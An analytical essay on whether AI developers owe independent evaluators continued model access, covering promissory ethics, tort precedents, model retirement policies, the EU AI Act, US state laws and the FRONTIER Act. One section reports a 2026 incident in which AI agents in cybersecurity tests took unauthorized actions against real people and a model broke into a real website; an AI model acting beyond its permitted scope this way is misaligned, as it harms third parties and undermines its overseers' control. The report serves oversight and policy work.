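Suppose the invented developer never wrote to the nonprofit, but its chief executive posted that independent evaluators would have ongoing access to its models. The nonprofit read the post, hired its three researchers and bought the equipment. The nonprofit's $175,000 reliance claim would probably fail, because the post didn't identify the nonprofit, the models or the length of access, and the developer had no reason to expect those expenses. A complaint to the attorney general might embarrass the developer, but it wouldn't get the nonprofit money to pay the researchers.

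The nonprofit would be in a stronger position if, before hiring anyone, it had emailed the developer's head of safety, quoted the post, set out its plan for three researchers over twelve months, and received the answer "yes, go ahead." The developer would then have made a promise directly to the nonprofit, knowing about the planned expenses. The post would help explain why the nonprofit believed the answer.

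## Weighing the moral case for and against continuing access

A nonprofit that hires researchers because a chief executive's post promised access probably has no legal claim when access ends. It may still have a fair complaint, because courts decline to enforce many promises that people ought to keep. Four arguments could support a moral duty to continue access: the developer invited the evaluator to count on it, took on a protective task that others then left to the developer, gained public trust from the evaluator's work, or exposes outsiders to a danger they cannot check themselves. The arguments differ on whom the developer would wrong by ending access, which affects how long access must last.

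### A developer that invited reliance

The argument from reliance has two premises. The first is that someone who deliberately assures another person that they will do something, knowing that the person wants this assurance, must do it unless the person releases them or they have a special justification. The second is that the developer gave the evaluator such an assurance about access. The developer must therefore provide access for as long as it said it would.

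The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defends the first premise in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), calling it Principle F, for fidelity. For it to apply, the developer must intend the evaluator to count on the access, the evaluator must know this, and each must know that the other knows, so vague encouragement isn't enough. In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) distinguishes two explanations of why people must keep promises. Some philosophers appeal to the rules of a useful social practice, while others say that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person who expected it to be kept. Principle F is of the second kind.

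An evaluator can appeal to Principle F even if it spent nothing. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), a set of course notes, recounts Scanlon's example of a man who asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have done nothing differently without your promise, yet you would wrong him by telling the story. Similarly, a small group that used only free credits has no reliance loss to claim in court, but it could fairly complain if the developer assured it of a year's access and ended it in the fifth month.

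Scanlon's Principle F requires people to do what they promised, while his other principles let them give a warning instead. Under one of those principles, people who lead someone to expect something, even through carelessness, must take reasonable steps to prevent that person from suffering a serious loss, and a timely warning may be enough. This principle often fits evaluators better than Principle F does. A developer that has shared three models with an evaluator may have promised nothing about a fourth. But if the developer has decided to withhold the fourth model and learns that the evaluator is hiring people to test it, the developer should tell the evaluator before anyone signs a contract.

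A minority of philosophers, including Neil MacCormick and Peter Singer, have held that even an explicit promise creates only a duty to protect people who rely on it. If they are right, a developer could get out of any promise by giving enough warning. But if you have promised a man not to tell an embarrassing story about him, warning him a week ahead that you will tell it does him no good, which is a good reason to reject this view.

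Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace raise a harder problem for Scanlon. Your promise can assure me only if I already have reason to believe you. That reason was supposed to be your duty to keep the promise, but the duty arises only once I am assured. They think a social practice of promising has to supply part of the explanation. Their objection matters here because developers have kept earlier pledges unevenly. If nobody believed a developer's next promise, Principle F would not apply to it, and an unreliable company would owe less than a reliable one. That is hard to accept, so Principle F is probably not the only source of the duty.

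Even a firm promise has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people owe promissory duties only to those they promised, but owe everyone the duty not to harm. Suppose a developer promises Apollo twelve months of access. METR cannot complain if the developer breaks that promise, and Apollo cannot demand access beyond the twelve months.

### A protective task that others left to the developer

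People who take on a protective task, and so lead others to leave it to them, must not drop it in a way that leaves anyone worse off. For example, if one boat sets out toward a drowning swimmer and the others hold back to give it room, its crew is less free to turn back than if it had stayed ashore. The same reasoning might apply to outside testing. Developers took on the task of having their models independently tested, and governments and customers left it to them, so on that reasoning a developer must not stop abruptly.

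American tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, has a similar rule. It appears in sections 323 and 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the Illinois Supreme Court reprinted in *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011). Section 323 covers someone who takes on a service, paid or unpaid, that they should recognize as necessary to protect another person. They are liable for physical harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care if that failure increased the risk or if the harm came from reliance on them. Section 324A extends the rule to harm suffered by third parties. It also applies when the person providing the service has taken over a duty that someone else owed to the third party.

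Courts applied similar reasoning to railroads that posted watchmen at crossings without a legal duty to do so. In *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930), a train in Cleveland hit a truck while the watchman was in or just outside his shanty. Stewart, a passenger in the truck, knew about the watchman and took his absence from the crossing to mean it was safe. The Sixth Circuit upheld the verdict for Stewart, reasoning that a railroad that has taught travelers to rely on a watchman must take reasonable care to warn them before it ends the practice. The court did not require the railroad to keep a watchman forever, and the New York Court of Appeals had already said in *Elias v. Lehigh Valley R.R. Co.* (1919) that a railroad could withdraw a flagman it had posted voluntarily.

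A developer resembles the railroad in *Erie* if it quietly stops sending models to outside evaluators while its customers assume the testing continues. The developer could largely correct this by announcing that the testing had stopped. Whether it owes anything to people who never knew about the testing is less clear. Judge Tuttle, in *Erie*, thought the railroad owed the warning to every traveler because it should have expected any of them to know about the watchman and rely on him.

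This argument also depends on whether others left the task to the developer. In *Bell*, two parents told their son that they would not tolerate drinking at his party and would monitor it. An 18-year-old guest allegedly drank there and died in a car accident. The Illinois Supreme Court found that the parents had no duty, because they had told only their son, had done nothing to stop the drinking, and had not led anyone to act differently. The court quoted an official comment that a volunteer may normally stop at any time, unless the help has left the other person worse off than before.

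American courts disagree about whether careless volunteers are liable only for making things worse. Waisman (2024), in *Making Things Worse, Failing to Make Things Better*, argues that their liability should be limited in this way, except in some emergencies. On that view, a developer that ends outside testing does wrong only if the public is now in more danger than if the testing had never started. This could happen if a government had put off building its own testing body because the voluntary program seemed adequate. Announcing the end of testing would not help much in that case, and the developer would have to continue until someone else could take over.

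These sections cover only physical harm in law. Taken as a moral argument, the undertaking rule protects the public, and the evaluator benefits only because it happens to be doing the testing.

### Trust gained from the evaluator's work

Developers expect outside testing to make people trust them more. When OpenAI announced its embedded assessments in November, it said public reports from independent assessors can give people "a clearer view" of how companies manage risks, according to ITPro. The argument from trust begins with the premise that nobody should keep benefiting from a reputation after removing what earned it. If an evaluator's work earned a developer some of its reputation for safety, the developer must either allow the scrutiny to continue or stop benefiting from what it earned.

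This is a weak argument for continued access, because the developer can instead end the arrangement, put dates on the old test results, and stop mentioning the evaluator when it advertises new models. The evaluator has also usually received something in return, such as data, publications and a better reputation. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol may give people reason for confidence in that model, but it doesn't entitle METR to test the next one.

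The developer owes more if it also benefits from an evaluator's silence. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, one person asked whether METR could say publicly that a developer had denied it necessary access. A METR researcher replied that METR usually reports such problems when it publishes its evaluation of the model. Another commenter thought METR had good reason not to disclose any special access, since other groups would then pester the developers, and evaluators depend on the developers' goodwill. Others objected that developers can easily refuse such requests. If evaluators keep quiet to preserve that goodwill, the public will think the testing is more thorough than it is. The developer should at least let an evaluator say that its access has ended and whether the developer gave a reason.

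### Danger that outsiders cannot check

The argument from risk is that people who expose others to serious danger must let someone independent examine it if those others can't. Developers of frontier models create such a danger, and outsiders can't examine a closed model without the developer's cooperation. Developers must therefore allow independent checking for as long as the danger lasts, whether or not they have promised access or given it before.

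Britain is a good example of such an outsider. It has no major AI developer of its own, as The Indian Express notes, but attackers could use American models against British companies. Ordinary researchers can't easily check these models either. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Shayne Longpre and colleagues listed flaws that independent testers had found in public models, including weaknesses in less widely used languages and ways around safety measures. They also noted that companies' terms often prohibited such research, so only a fairly small group chosen by the companies had legal permission to do it.

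A developer could object that it already tests its own models and publishes the results, but the public would have to take its word for them, and even its own employees may be worried. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni and the two other safety researchers OpenAI dismissed had raised concerns internally about possible new model designs that would make AI more capable but harder to understand. If they are right, outsiders will need more access. RUSI also expects evaluators to need more access as models become more sophisticated, and notes that there is no agreement on how much is adequate.

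The argument supports lasting access, but not for any particular evaluator. A developer that replaced METR with an equally competent and independent body would still meet its duty to the public. The argument also applies less to models whose weights anyone can download, since outsiders can examine those without the developer's permission. Nor does it settle whether a company should choose who inspects it. A government may be better placed to choose, but until one does, only the developer can give evaluators access.

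### The case against a lasting duty

A developer that gives away access for a year has not promised a second year, and it would be odd if its generosity obliged it to continue. Under Guam's civil code (*18 GCA § 55302*), someone who provides a service for free may generally stop at any time, but someone who asked to be entrusted with the task must complete it. A developer that approached an evaluator and persuaded it to drop other work is in a similar position. A host may ask a guest who pays no rent to leave, but should give them time to pack. Likewise, even a developer that never sought out an evaluator can treat it unfairly by ending access without notice.

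A duty to continue might also discourage developers from granting access. The Illinois Supreme Court had this worry about volunteers in general and wrote that holding the parents liable would amount to "punishing people for thinking out loud." A cautious lawyer might advise a developer never to admit an evaluator it could not remove. This is a serious objection to a permanent duty but a much weaker one to a duty to give a month's notice, which places little burden on the developer. Insecure access also deters researchers. Longpre and colleagues warned that the risk of losing an account may dissuade those who need it for their other work.

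Giving outsiders access takes staff time and puts security and trade secrets at risk. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI suspected the three dismissed researchers of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The researchers dispute the company's account and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Whoever is right, the designs are among OpenAI's most valuable secrets, and an embedded evaluator could leak them as easily as an employee.

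Developers can often reduce these drawbacks without ending access. Anthropic withholds its model designs from METR but shares much else. Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's equipment and must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* argued that the added risk could stay small if, say, one outsider had access for every five employees who did. Secrecy is also a poor reason to close an ordinary API account, since the holder sees little that other customers do not. The demand on staff time is harder to reduce, and a small company could fairly limit how many evaluators it hosts.

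Evaluators can also become dependent on a company, and a group whose entire research program relies on one company's models has a reason to be gentle with it. Permanent access might make the two sides too comfortable with each other, but access that the company can end at any moment gives the evaluator even more reason to be careful about what it writes. A fixed term addresses both problems if the company cannot remove the evaluator for its findings during the term and the personnel change when it ends. American law requires the partner who leads a listed company's financial audit to step down from that role after five years, though the firm may stay.

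Developers may also have good reasons to change evaluators. A new model may raise biological risks that the current evaluator is not qualified to test, and OpenAI says it wants to work with several outside groups that have different expertise. A change is suspicious if it follows a critical report or if the replacement depends on the developer for most of its income. Changing evaluators also makes results harder to compare over time, so the old evaluator should have a chance to explain its methods and unresolved concerns to the new one.

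### Three days to stop using Codex

OpenAI's retirement of Codex in March 2023 shows the difference between warning people that a model will disappear and keeping it available. Codex was a version of GPT-3 trained to write code, and researchers mostly used the code-davinci-002 variant. OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting the model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 computer science papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, probably an undercount.

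OpenAI had some excuse, because it had offered Codex as a free beta for more than a year. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, Willison nevertheless called the decision a major strategic misstep and said that the three days' notice was shaking people's confidence in the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* reports that after widespread criticism, Sam Altman wrote, "We didn’t realize how much people liked this model", and promised to keep supporting it for researchers. Researchers had to apply through OpenAI's access program, which offered the model only "for a limited period of time". AI Snake Oil complained that OpenAI had not said who would qualify or how long access would last.

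Six months' notice would have let people in the middle of an experiment finish their runs, save the outputs and test a replacement. But it would not have helped someone who wanted to check one of the Codex papers in 2024. Without continued access to Codex, a reader who got a different result from GPT-3.5 could not tell whether the paper was wrong or the newer model behaved differently.

OpenAI owed notice to people already using Codex because it could foresee disrupting their work. It had made no assurances to later readers of Codex research, so a duty to preserve the model for them has to rest on the public's interest in checking research. That interest is strongest for findings about danger. If a paper reports that a retired model helped users plan a cyberattack, other researchers should be able to check whether it did.

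### What developers now promise for retired models

OpenAI now gives much longer notice, promising at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. In June 2026, it announced that it would shut down o3 on December 11. Specialized variants get at least three months, but a preview model may get only about two weeks. If OpenAI released a free experimental model like Codex today and labeled it a preview, researchers could get little more notice than they did in 2023.

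Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but it has gone further on preservation. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that researchers still have much to learn from old models. It did not promise to let anyone use the models after retirement. Keeping the weights is cheap, but the company says the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi praised the promise but said the company still had to find practical ways to preserve access.

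Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, but kept available to paying users of its chatbot and, on request, through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says Anthropic would grant these requests liberally but makes no commitment to do the same for other models. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API on November 30, 2026, after 61 days' notice. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to test that model before release, and evaluators now have no standard way to repeat that rushed test on Anthropic's own platform. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies".

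Storing a model's weights costs so little that a developer has almost no excuse for deleting them if outsiders have studied the model. Serving every old model to everyone is a much larger burden. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weights and run the model for a limited time when a researcher has a specific result to check. OpenAI partly allows for this. It says developers who use its models may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, though a small research group might not be able to afford it.

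### When a failed test justifies suspension

In July 2026, outside cybersecurity tests went wrong at two organizations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given AI agents internet access and a simulated network to attack, with the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute counted 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm but conceded that some of the actions had come close to causing it. At the testing company Irregular, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and a model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of its fictional target.

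The institute admitted several mistakes. It had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved, it had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and it had no live monitoring designed for the test. Some of its instructions also led an agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not complete the task within the permitted limits. But its security team noticed the activity, and the institute stopped all related runs within about an hour. It then published its findings, promised tighter controls and said it planned to have METR independently review the incident. Irregular paused its tests and began fixing the problem.

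A developer would have been justified in suspending either test at once, because it should not have to negotiate while an agent is attacking strangers. But this reason applies only to tests with similar dangers, and only until the evaluator has fixed those dangers. The incident would not have justified ending the institute's separate work on protections against biological misuse, for example. A longer suspension would be easier to defend if an evaluator had hidden the incident or refused to change its methods.

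OpenAI took a measured approach. On August 4 it said it would review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and sets conditions for stopping. It also planned clearer rules for reporting incidents, a reasonable concern given that the institute had told the company about the activity on August 3, six days after discovering it. OpenAI said it looked forward to continuing its work with the institute and would keep working with Irregular. It did not announce a suspension of either.

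Nothing public connects the July incident to the institute's loss of access that September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* mentions the incident but says the reasons for Anthropic's decision had not been confirmed. ITPro's later report on the White House's request does not attribute the loss of access to the institute's mistakes either. A developer that suspends an evaluator over an incident should say so, because otherwise the evaluator cannot know what to fix.

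### How long each argument can keep access open

The arguments support different duties, and only the danger to outsiders supports access with no end date.

| Ground for the duty | People the developer would wrong | What it owes them |
|---|---|---|
| A clear assurance of access | The evaluator it assured | Access for the promised period, unless it has a special justification |
| Past access that led to foreseeable expense | The evaluator | Early warning, or compensation for a loss that a warning would have prevented |
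| A protective task that others left to it | People who depend on the testing | A public announcement, and time for someone else to take over if they would otherwise be worse off |
| Trust gained from the evaluator's work | Customers and the public | An honest account of what testing has stopped and why |
| Danger that outsiders cannot check | Everyone exposed to it | Independent checking while the danger lasts, by any competent evaluator |

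A particular evaluator can claim lasting access only if nobody else could do its work. Suppose only one group has the equipment and security clearance to test whether a model could help someone build biological weapons. The developer should then keep giving that group access until another is ready, even if its promise of access has expired. A developer tired of the group's criticism would have to help train a successor before ending the group's access.

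In the invented case, the developer should restore the nonprofit's access for the rest of the promised twelve months, unless it has a special justification, such as a serious security problem that it could not fix less drastically. If it had never promised a period, it would owe the nonprofit a reason and enough notice for the nonprofit to finish its experiments and avoid new expenses. After the twelve months, the developer may decline to renew, but if its models are still dangerous, it should let another independent evaluator test them.

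## Finding duties of access in statutes and regulatory codes

A developer may have a moral duty to let some competent outsider check its dangerous models, but it can ignore that duty until a law requires the check. A few laws now require outside checks. The European Union can order a developer to open a model to experts the EU chooses, and Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither law gives METR, Apollo or a university group a right to keep the access it already has.

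An evaluator reading a law should ask who must give access, to whom, to what, for how long, and who enforces the duty. The table lists the answers for the EU's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice, state laws in Illinois, California and New York, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. It also includes the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and gives researchers a legal route to data.

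| Law | Who must give access | To whom | To what | For how long | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Developers of general-purpose models, on request | The EU's AI Office and experts whom the European Commission appoints | Whatever the evaluation needs, including weights and source code | No fixed period; each request sets a deadline for opening access | The Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
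| EU code of practice | Developers that signed its safety chapter and make the riskiest models | Qualified independent evaluators | Suitable versions of the model, and information about it | Long enough for the test; the code suggests 20 business days for most | The Commission, indirectly, through the AI Act |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | An auditor the developer hires | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | One audit a year from 2028 | The state attorney general |
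| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody; large developers only disclose how they use outsiders | Nobody in particular | No required access | No required period | The state attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large and very large frontier developers | An auditor; for very large developers, also a licensed verifier | Records, staff and systems | Yearly audits; continuing assessment by the verifier | The US attorney general and participating states |
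| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Data needed to study risks to society | As the approved request provides | National regulators and the Commission |

### Europe's power to send in its own experts

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer obeys the Act, if the information the office has already demanded isn't enough. Especially after an alert from the EU's scientific panel, the office may also investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, and it must give reasons and mention the possible fines when it requests access.

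In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added the practical details. The European Commission may ask for model weights, source code, the servers that host the model, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. As written, these powers go further than METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which excludes model architecture.

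A developer can send the Commission reasoned objections to an expert, but it cannot dismiss the expert. The regulation lets the Commission end an appointment if a change puts the expert's independence in serious doubt, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the developer clearly proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. The grounds do not include an unwelcome finding. Among the table's rules for AI models, this one best protects an evaluator from the company it is evaluating.

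The protection begins only once the European Commission has appointed someone, and no evaluator can demand an appointment. Evaluators who gained their experience inside the companies may find it harder to be appointed, because the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous twelve months when it judges independence. If Apollo applied, it would have to explain its pilot at OpenAI, though the contract wouldn't automatically disqualify it.

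Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers must comply with requests for access or face fines, which can reach €600 million for a company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

### What the European code adds

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, but it does not require them to use outsiders. The code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Signing it is voluntary; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that did not sign are still bound by the Act and have to show compliance some other way.

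Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators in addition to internal testers. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, adequate security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The developer must give them suitable access, information, time and resources. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most risks and methods. Apollo and the UK institute had far less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

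One of the code's two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. This exception should cover a small update that scores no higher on the relevant tests of dangerous abilities, but it would be hard to use for a much stronger successor.

The other exception is for a developer that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could abuse this exception by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept, so the AI Office would have to look at the terms as well as the search.

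The code also covers the period after release, which matters more for continued access. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its chain of thought, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants. They promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find.

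That promise applies only to evaluators who do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. A signatory that closed an evaluator's account because of a critical report would break the code if the evaluator had met these conditions. The signatory could still choose other qualified evaluators next time without breaking the code, and a rejected applicant has no right of appeal.

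### Three state laws and one audit

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as built on the same template. As DLA Piper (2026) summarizes it, developers publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, release a transparency report with each model, and report serious incidents to the state. Advocates also wanted the California and New York laws to require audits, but that requirement was dropped from both, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

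A large developer in California must have a framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. It can lawfully disclose that they took no part, unless it promised otherwise in its framework, because the law also requires it to follow that framework. For example, if the framework commits the developer to having METR test every frontier model, leaving METR out is a violation, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

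The company can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so METR's removal would be public. This protection is modest, though evaluators can use it right away by checking whether a developer's framework names them, or at least commits the developer to outside testing before each release. A framework that refers only to using third parties "where appropriate" contains almost nothing to enforce.

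Illinois has the only enacted audit requirement of the three. The governor signed the law on July 7, 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit a significant new obligation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and met its duties to publish and report, and assesses its internal controls. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test a model, so a competent accounting firm with a few AI specialists might be able to do the audit without running experiments.

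The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for this work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff or access to working systems, though an auditor could argue that some records make no sense without them.

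Enforcement is similarly weak because the Act does not list refusing an auditor a document among the failures that carry a penalty. To penalize a refusal, the attorney general would have to argue that an audit without the necessary access does not meet the Act's requirements. If that argument succeeded, the penalty could reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. Nobody else, including the auditor, can sue under the Act.

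Evaluators also fall outside the Act's whistleblower rules, which protect only employees responsible for risks of serious incidents. A METR researcher working in Anthropic's office, for example, is still METR's employee. The researcher could report a critical safety incident to the state, as any member of the public can, but the Act would not prevent Anthropic from ending the researcher's access afterward.

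The Act does remove one possible excuse for withholding early access. It requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new model, but sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can give Apollo an unfinished checkpoint to evaluate without having to publish a report on it.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a national system with two levels of outside review. A developer would need an annual compliance audit if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

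The verifier would have a broader job than the Illinois auditor. It would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, including for models used only inside the company, and report at least every six months. The company would have to give the verifier timely access to records, staff and systems. Each report would have to describe any material limits the company placed on that access, and would go to the government and the company at the same time.

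If these rules had applied to Apollo's dispute with OpenAI, Apollo could have put its complaint about scope in an official report instead of a public post, and the government could have acted on it. A very large developer that refused access would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to provide the access, which would be more useful to the evaluator than a penalty.

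Smaller specialist evaluators might take part as subcontractors to a verifier. A group like Transluce could review alignment tests without the staff needed for a complete assessment. Its access would then depend on the verifier's contract, and the verifier could drop the group.

The bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, and that the House sent it to two committees. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could become part of a combined bill in December. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

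Its effect on state law is also changing. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits. That could have blocked the Illinois audit before it began, though Illinois might have argued that its law, from earlier in July, was not new. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released an outline on November 19, but not the revised text. Under the outline, stronger state laws would survive.

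OpenAI supports the bill. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology is more cautious about what audits can achieve. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her saying outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The bill supplies one such tool by letting the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

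The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the National Security Agency, rather than a private evaluator, access to their most powerful models before release, generally for 30 days. The bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, said that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. For now, a June executive order keeps such access voluntary.

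### Whether a developer can replace an unwelcome auditor

The Illinois General Assembly required AI developers to hire an auditor each year but wrote no rule on replacing one. After a critical audit, a developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, but it can apparently hire a different auditor for the next year without explaining why.

A company might dismiss an auditor before there is a report to publish, then pay another firm to finish the audit on time. The ban on tying payment to an audit's results offers auditors some protection. If a developer offered next year's contract in return for a clean report, the auditor could argue that this broke the ban. The argument is reasonable, but no court has considered it, and the audit rule isn't yet in force.

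The Act also forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but it doesn't define "financial interest". If Anthropic chose Accenture as its auditor, for example, someone would have to decide whether their joint business group counts.

The FRONTIER Act has no clause on replacing a verifier either, though it gives a developer less to gain by doing so. Since the government receives each report when the developer does, dismissing the verifier afterward would not hide the findings. The Commerce Department could order another assessment to check them. A verifier would also risk its license if it approved safeguards that proved inadequate, which gives it a reason not to approve weak ones to please its client. But the developer would still choose among the licensed firms, and a firm known for strictness might get no clients.

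Financial regulators have dealt for decades with companies that want to dismiss their auditors. EU law lets a company dismiss its statutory auditor only on proper grounds, which do not include a disagreement about accounting treatment or audit procedures. American rules let a listed company change auditors freely, but it must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements. The former auditor must write a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Either rule would work for AI audits, but the European one protects the auditor's position, while the American one mostly ensures that investors learn of a dispute.

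### How European researchers get platform data

Researchers who study online platforms already have something closer to a legal right of access under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The article covers data held by the largest platforms and search engines, not access to AI models in general. A researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request with a deadline for providing the data.

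To pass the vetting, researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and make their results public free of charge. They must also show that they need the data to study systemic risks or the platform's efforts to reduce them. A university group would have little trouble meeting the first condition, while a company that sells safety tests would probably fail.

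The platform has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to provide what the researcher needs. The regulator then has 15 days to decide. The regulator, not the platform, can end a vetted researcher's access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, but it must first let the researcher respond.

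An evaluator with these protections would be in a much better position than Apollo or METR is now. But rules that took effect in October 2025 give the regulator up to 80 working days, about four months, to decide on an application. A developer could finish training a model, test it and release it in that time.

Researchers' loss of access to data from X, formerly Twitter, showed why they wanted such a law. The company had offered academics generous free access to public posts since 2021. It ended the program in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, and reportedly asked $42,000 a month for its cheapest large-scale access. Researchers who had built years of work on the free data had no contract guaranteeing continued access.

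The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over a separate rule in Article 40 that gives researchers access to public data without the full vetting. Two years later it fined X €120 million. It found that X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and that X's application process needlessly obstructed them. The fine also covered misleading verification badges and a poor archive of advertisements. X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

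A fine issued two years later does little to help researchers study a recent election, so some have tried to enforce the law themselves in court. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International data about the German election, but it lifted the order that May. Delay would be an even worse problem for AI evaluators, because a developer can withdraw a model before a regulator reaches a decision. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its API within about fourteen months of releasing it, less time than the Commission took to decide the case against X.

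### Inspectors whom the company cannot dismiss

"Employee-like access" has a close precedent in nuclear power. Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants. Federal rules require each plant to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to identification and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming.

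The owner of a nuclear plant can dispute an inspector's findings but cannot choose a different inspector. The agency assigns inspectors and normally limits them to seven years at one site so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The public can therefore count on there always being an inspector at the plant, even though no individual inspector has a right to stay. A contract with an AI developer usually doesn't separate continued outside access from a particular auditor's right to stay.

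The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps teams of examiners at the largest national banks year-round. The banks pay fees to the agency, so an examiner's salary doesn't depend on a particular bank's approval.

An examiner may still face pressure from the regulator. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, who had been examining Goldman Sachs. She alleged that her superiors had wanted her to change a critical finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without a trial. A law that takes away a company's power to remove inspectors has to give that power to someone else, who may also dislike the findings.

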